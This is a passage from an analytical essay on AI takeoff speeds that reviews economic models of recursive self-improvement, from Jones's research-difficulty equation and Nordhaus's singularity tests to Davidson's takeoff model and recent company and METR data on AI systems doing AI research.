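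Defenders had published answers to parts of Thorstad's case before he made it. Against the objection that returns diminish, Chalmers cited the example of Turing, and Yudkowsky cited human evolution. Each is a single case, and neither shows that large gains would continue far beyond the human level, so Thorstad is right that they can't support a confident prediction of an intelligence explosion.

One objection to his point about performance is that steady improvement on one scale can be exponential on another. In chess ratings, for example, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points per decade improves steadily in rating while its odds grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale measures how much better the program would be at designing its successor. The bottleneck argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how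 intelligence is measured. A machine could work on removing the bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is an experiment that takes a year, better thinking may reduce the number of experiments without shortening any of them.

Ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion either. Suppose each doubling of a system's capability takes three times as much research as the last. If each doubling also lets the machines do four times as much research per year, the next one takes less time. If it lets them do only twice as much, the next one takes longer. Thorstad shows that the difficulty probably rises, but that isn't enough to tell which case is real.

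## How economists and forecasters model takeoff

Economists have long measured how quickly research gets harder in ordinary industries. Over the past decade or so, they and some forecasters have applied the same methods to AI, which may help answer the question Thorstad's argument leaves open. They list the inputs to research, such as people, chips and data, and use past records to estimate how much progress each input produces. Then they look for an input that might run short, and usually give a range of outcomes instead of a date.

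### The condition for acceleration

Many of these models begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of a technology, for example how efficiently AI software uses its chips, and let S be the effort that goes into research. The growth rate of the technology is then

(dA/dt)/A = k·S^λ·A^(−β).

The number k only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for what Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. The exponent β (beta) describes the "fishing-out effect", in which researchers find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.6, each doubling of the technology takes about 1.5 times as much useful research as the one before.

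With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on those chips, so S rises in proportion to A. With A in place of S, the equation becomes

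(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as the technology improves only if λ is larger than β. For example, let λ be 0.8 and β 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the number of artificial researchers also doubles, and together they do 1.74 times as much useful research. The next doubling needs 1.52 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 13 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a year and this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

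Multiplying both sides by A gives a growth equation with the exponent 1 + λ − β. This is the same exponent that separated Kurzweil's smooth curve from Moravec's infinite one, and researchers can now try to measure it.

They don't need to measure λ and β separately. If a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For example, if an industry's research effort doubles every five years and its level of technology doubles every ten, λ/β is one half.

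Such a loop may have operated before. Ord describes a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that over the past million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people, so the population grew along a hyperbola. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, thought it plausible that population growth had driven the acceleration and would no longer do so, because fertility now limits population more than food does. Software that could do research would restart the loop, since a company can run as many copies of a program as its chips allow.

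### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, looked for signs of a singularity, which he defined as economy-wide growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his model, computers and software, which he calls information capital, get cheaper and replace labour. The outcome depends on how readily firms switch from one to the other, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 percent more computing relative to labour, and its share of their spending rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 9 percent more, and its share falls.

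A share that keeps rising eventually makes growth explode, because the economy then consists mostly of computers that help to produce more computers. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Nordhaus's illustration, in which the workforce stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, and it goes off the chart after about seventy years.

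Nordhaus then checked six predictions of the model against American data that mostly ended around 2014.

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Firms replace labour with capital easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, since the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
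| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industries | No |

The last test checked for gains that statisticians might have missed. Two of the six predictions held, and if those two trends continued, the economy would take about a century to reach a singularity. Futurism instead lists seven indicators, two of which pass. The Overcoming Bias post says the evidence had the opposite sign in four of the six cases. This is slightly overstated, because Nordhaus called the first result ambiguous.

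These tests are good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole has been speeding up for a long time. If it had, productivity growth should have risen after the 1950s. The tests are much weaker evidence against Good and Vinge, who expected the explosion to begin only when machines could do the inventing. Finney had given Hanson much the same answer in 1998. In Nordhaus's model, no machine does research. Growth accelerates because computers gradually get cheaper, so there would be decades of warning, and a feedback loop inside a few AI companies might give far less. One reader in the forum discussion thought economic arguments of this kind would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below half but still leave a meaningful chance of one soon.

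### Tasks that resist automation

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen if machines took over most tasks but not all. Farming is a possible precedent. As it became much more productive and food got cheaper, people spent most of their money on other things, so further improvements in farming now do little for the whole economy. If automated tasks follow this pattern, growth will depend on whichever tasks are essential and hard to improve. The economists also derived conditions under which automation leads to explosive growth, and the outcome depends heavily on whether any essential, hard-to-improve tasks remain.

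Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning inside AI research. If two processes each use half the computing power for training and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double until AI can help with the other. This follows from Amdahl's law, which Sotala had applied to Engelbart's team. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

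The nine economists therefore expect "growth spurts", periods in which AI speeds up its own development until it reaches something it can't yet improve. They think AI will help most with work whose results people can check easily, such as making a program run faster. They expect it to help less with new designs for AI systems, which researchers can judge only after an expensive training run.

They also distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving AI from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A system could become superb at optimising algorithms, and so speed up its own development, without getting much better at running a hospital. Chalmers had likewise warned that growth might occur in the wrong abilities. In that case, AI efficiency could explode while Nordhaus's figures barely moved.

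### Slow takeoff and Davidson's model

In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check after the event. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At around 3 percent, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than the world economy has ever grown.

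Christiano expected a slow takeoff because slightly weaker AI systems should come before the most powerful ones and already be in wide use when those arrived. But his definition measures economic output, so if a company's systems improved enormously in private before it sold anything, the result could count as a fast takeoff even if the research had taken years.

In 2023, while he was at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built a detailed model of the period before full automation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which he wrote with Tom Houlden, says the model covers all the inputs to AI progress, including research on chips and rising spending on computing, and allows AI to take over research one part at a time. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them, and his central estimate was about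 three years.

The model has no sudden threshold at the human level, so Walsh's objection doesn't apply. But it still requires a guess at how much computing it would take to train a system that can do every task. Moravec and Kurzweil faced a similar problem when they estimated the brain's computing power, and nobody has solved it since.

### An explosion in software alone

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can install a better program on its existing chips at once. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software improvements alone could sustain the loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Evidence on how much past research improved AI algorithms suggests to them that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems do all the research.

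They considered two obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often requires expensive experiments. They found possible ways around both, since more efficient algorithms also make training runs and experiments cheaper and faster. Ord accepts that this could speed up the loop for a while, but he expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end the explosive phase.

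Ord also points out that the A in these models measures efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many artificial researchers, but each one is no cleverer than before. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Vinge would have recognised this distinction between many minds of the existing kind and "strong superhumanity".

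In Davidson and Houlden's model, the size of such an explosion depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, on the returns to further research, and on how far existing software is from the best possible. That distance limits the explosion however strong the feedback is. If the best possible software were a hundred times as efficient as today's, there would be room for fewer than seven doublings. Forecasters can't measure the distance directly, so it has to be one of the model's least certain inputs.

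Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to study whether a company that lacks computing for experiments can make up for it by adding researchers. It can in one version of their model, but mostly can't in another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems. In that version, extra artificial researchers would have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could investigate the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

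Another study they cite, by Hans Gundlach and others, found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If researchers' best ideas work only on very large training runs, better software won't help much without more chips. But the difference may instead reflect what researchers were looking for, which would be more hopeful for anyone expecting a software explosion. Companies were buying more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for ideas that work at a large scale. With a fixed stock of chips they might have found different ones, but the historical record can't show whether they would have.

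### How strong is the loop now?

By 2026 people were using "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. In a note on the economics paper for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors write that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research done entirely by machines. The paper examines the narrower question of whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed fixed.

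Cunningham and colleagues find that the answer depends on three numbers multiplied together. The loop is self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI > 1.

The return to research, λ/β, measures how fast the efficiency of AI algorithms grows relative to the effort devoted to improving them. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an estimate of 1.

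They measure an AI system's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests. Doubling the computing power used to train a system has typically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15 percent more productive.

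The estimate of AI's effect on engineers' productivity starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, though they were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort about one and a half times, and each doubling would take longer than the one before unless the company added people or chips.

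The economists call this a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the result. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The 9 percent is also an average over about sixteen points, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19 percent.

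Other corrections point the opposite way. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the average falls to about 4 percent a point. Total research effort also rises by less than the engineers' speedup, because research needs chips as well as people. The authors conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present but getting stronger. That seems a fair reading of these figures, though the margin is small enough that better data could easily overturn the conclusion.

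Their calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Under the paper's formula for this wider loop, buying training chips would be enough to make up the shortfall if each extra point on the index raised a company's budget for them by about 6 percent. The authors expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. Sandberg had suggested the same change to Kurzweil's model when he asked why spending shouldn't depend on knowledge.

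*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model that allows for several companies. In it, self-improvement becomes self-amplifying when feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can reach this threshold even when no single company could do so alone. Hanson had argued that useful tools come from large communities, and in this model such a community could have an intelligence explosion without any one winner. The field can also cross the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress can be fast without crossing it. An observer who watches only the speed of new releases could therefore miss a crossing or infer one that hasn't happened.

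### AI doing AI research

The best data on the loop come from the companies. *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a progression from chatbots that produced short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports from Anthropic's figures that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of the coding tool Claude Code, and that the amount of code per person had risen eightfold.

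An eightfold rise in code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because programs can be longer than necessary and researchers do much besides programming. The same report, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, includes a more relevant comparison of how well AI models and human researchers choose the next step in a research project. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This ability is close to what researchers call taste, the skill that many people expected AI to lack for longest.

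OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That is roughly $150,000 over a working year, as much as a good salary. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Both figures measure cost rather than the value of the work, and a company that can use its own models cheaply may spend heavily on work of modest value. The hundredfold increase may also have started from a very small share.

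Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. A controlled study a year earlier found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved much since then, but people's estimates of their own speed are still weak evidence.

METR also tested AI on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then started six AI models from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. By METR's rough estimate, people would have gained about 4 percent for that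 money, while the AI agents made only small contributions.

This was a hard test because the volunteers had already found the easier improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples. Such a robot can clear the lower branches quickly and then have nothing left to do. Early successes therefore don't show whether agents are about to stall or are still becoming more capable. The useful evidence is whether each new model finds improvements that the last one couldn't.

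Forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which the typical expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) an 8 percent chance, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't directly conflict, because a system might build its successor without doing so much faster than people would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, makes the related point that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself."

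### How close the models come to the futurists

The economists write far more cautiously than Vinge or Kurzweil, but some of their results are surprisingly similar. METR's note discusses shortages of data, chips and experiments, finds none of the evidence for them overwhelming, and says METR "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities." The note's central estimate of the return to research is exactly on the border that Moravec identified in 2003. The exact match means little because the estimate is based on rounded figures, but the data don't place AI safely on the slow side of that border.

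Researchers agree more than their differing definitions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Horvitz and his co-authors, in a paper published on September 28, 2026, set a lower bar of years of progress in months, which doesn't require λ/β to exceed 1. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research run ten times as fast, which would bring a decade of ordinary progress each year with no further acceleration.

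Ord's own forecast of the shape of an explosion is close to Kurzweil's. He finds it plausible that growth would start at the steady rate human researchers can sustain, speed up as machines take over the work, settle into a much faster steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Like Kurzweil's curve, his outpaces an exponential for a time without becoming infinite, but machines that design better machines drive it, as Good and Vinge had proposed.

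Some researchers now expect even faster change than Kurzweil's rule implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress "decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months." If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil said, it will be about eleven times the 2000 rate by 2035. Compressing decades into a few years would roughly match that pace, and compressing them into a few months would far exceed it. Forethought's claim depends on AI being able to replace researchers, while Kurzweil expected the doubling to continue regardless.

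| | Vinge | Kurzweil | Bostrom | Economic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What grows** | The intelligence of the most capable minds | Computing power per dollar, then technology in general | The intelligence of an AI system | Software efficiency, AI capabilities or economic output |
| **What drives it** | Superhuman minds that create better ones, with competition pushing people to build the first | Better tools, rising investment and new paradigms | Optimisation power, which comes increasingly from the system itself | AI that adds to research effort, and revenue that pays for more chips |
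| **What could stop it** | Software too complex to manage, or machines that can't think as people do | No new paradigm when the old one runs out; physical limits, though not this century | Recalcitrance that rises faster than optimisation power | Ideas that get harder to find, or shortages of chips, data or human skill |
| **Expected speed** | Most likely a very hard takeoff, perhaps in hours | Smooth growth, with the Singularity in 2045 | Fast or moderate, with a slow takeoff improbable | From a brief spurt to a lasting acceleration; about three years in Davidson's central estimate |
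| **Treatment of uncertainty** | Ranked scenarios and a window of 2005 to 2030, without probabilities | Exact dates, with the claim that large errors would barely move them | Scenarios described as more or less likely | Thresholds, ranges and probabilities, with several inputs that nobody has measured |
| **What would count against it** | Large software projects that keep failing, or no superhuman mind by 2030 | Computing power per dollar that falls well behind the curve, or no pass in the Turing test by 2029 | Little in advance, since nobody can measure recalcitrance independently | A loop that stays below the threshold even as AI does more of the research |
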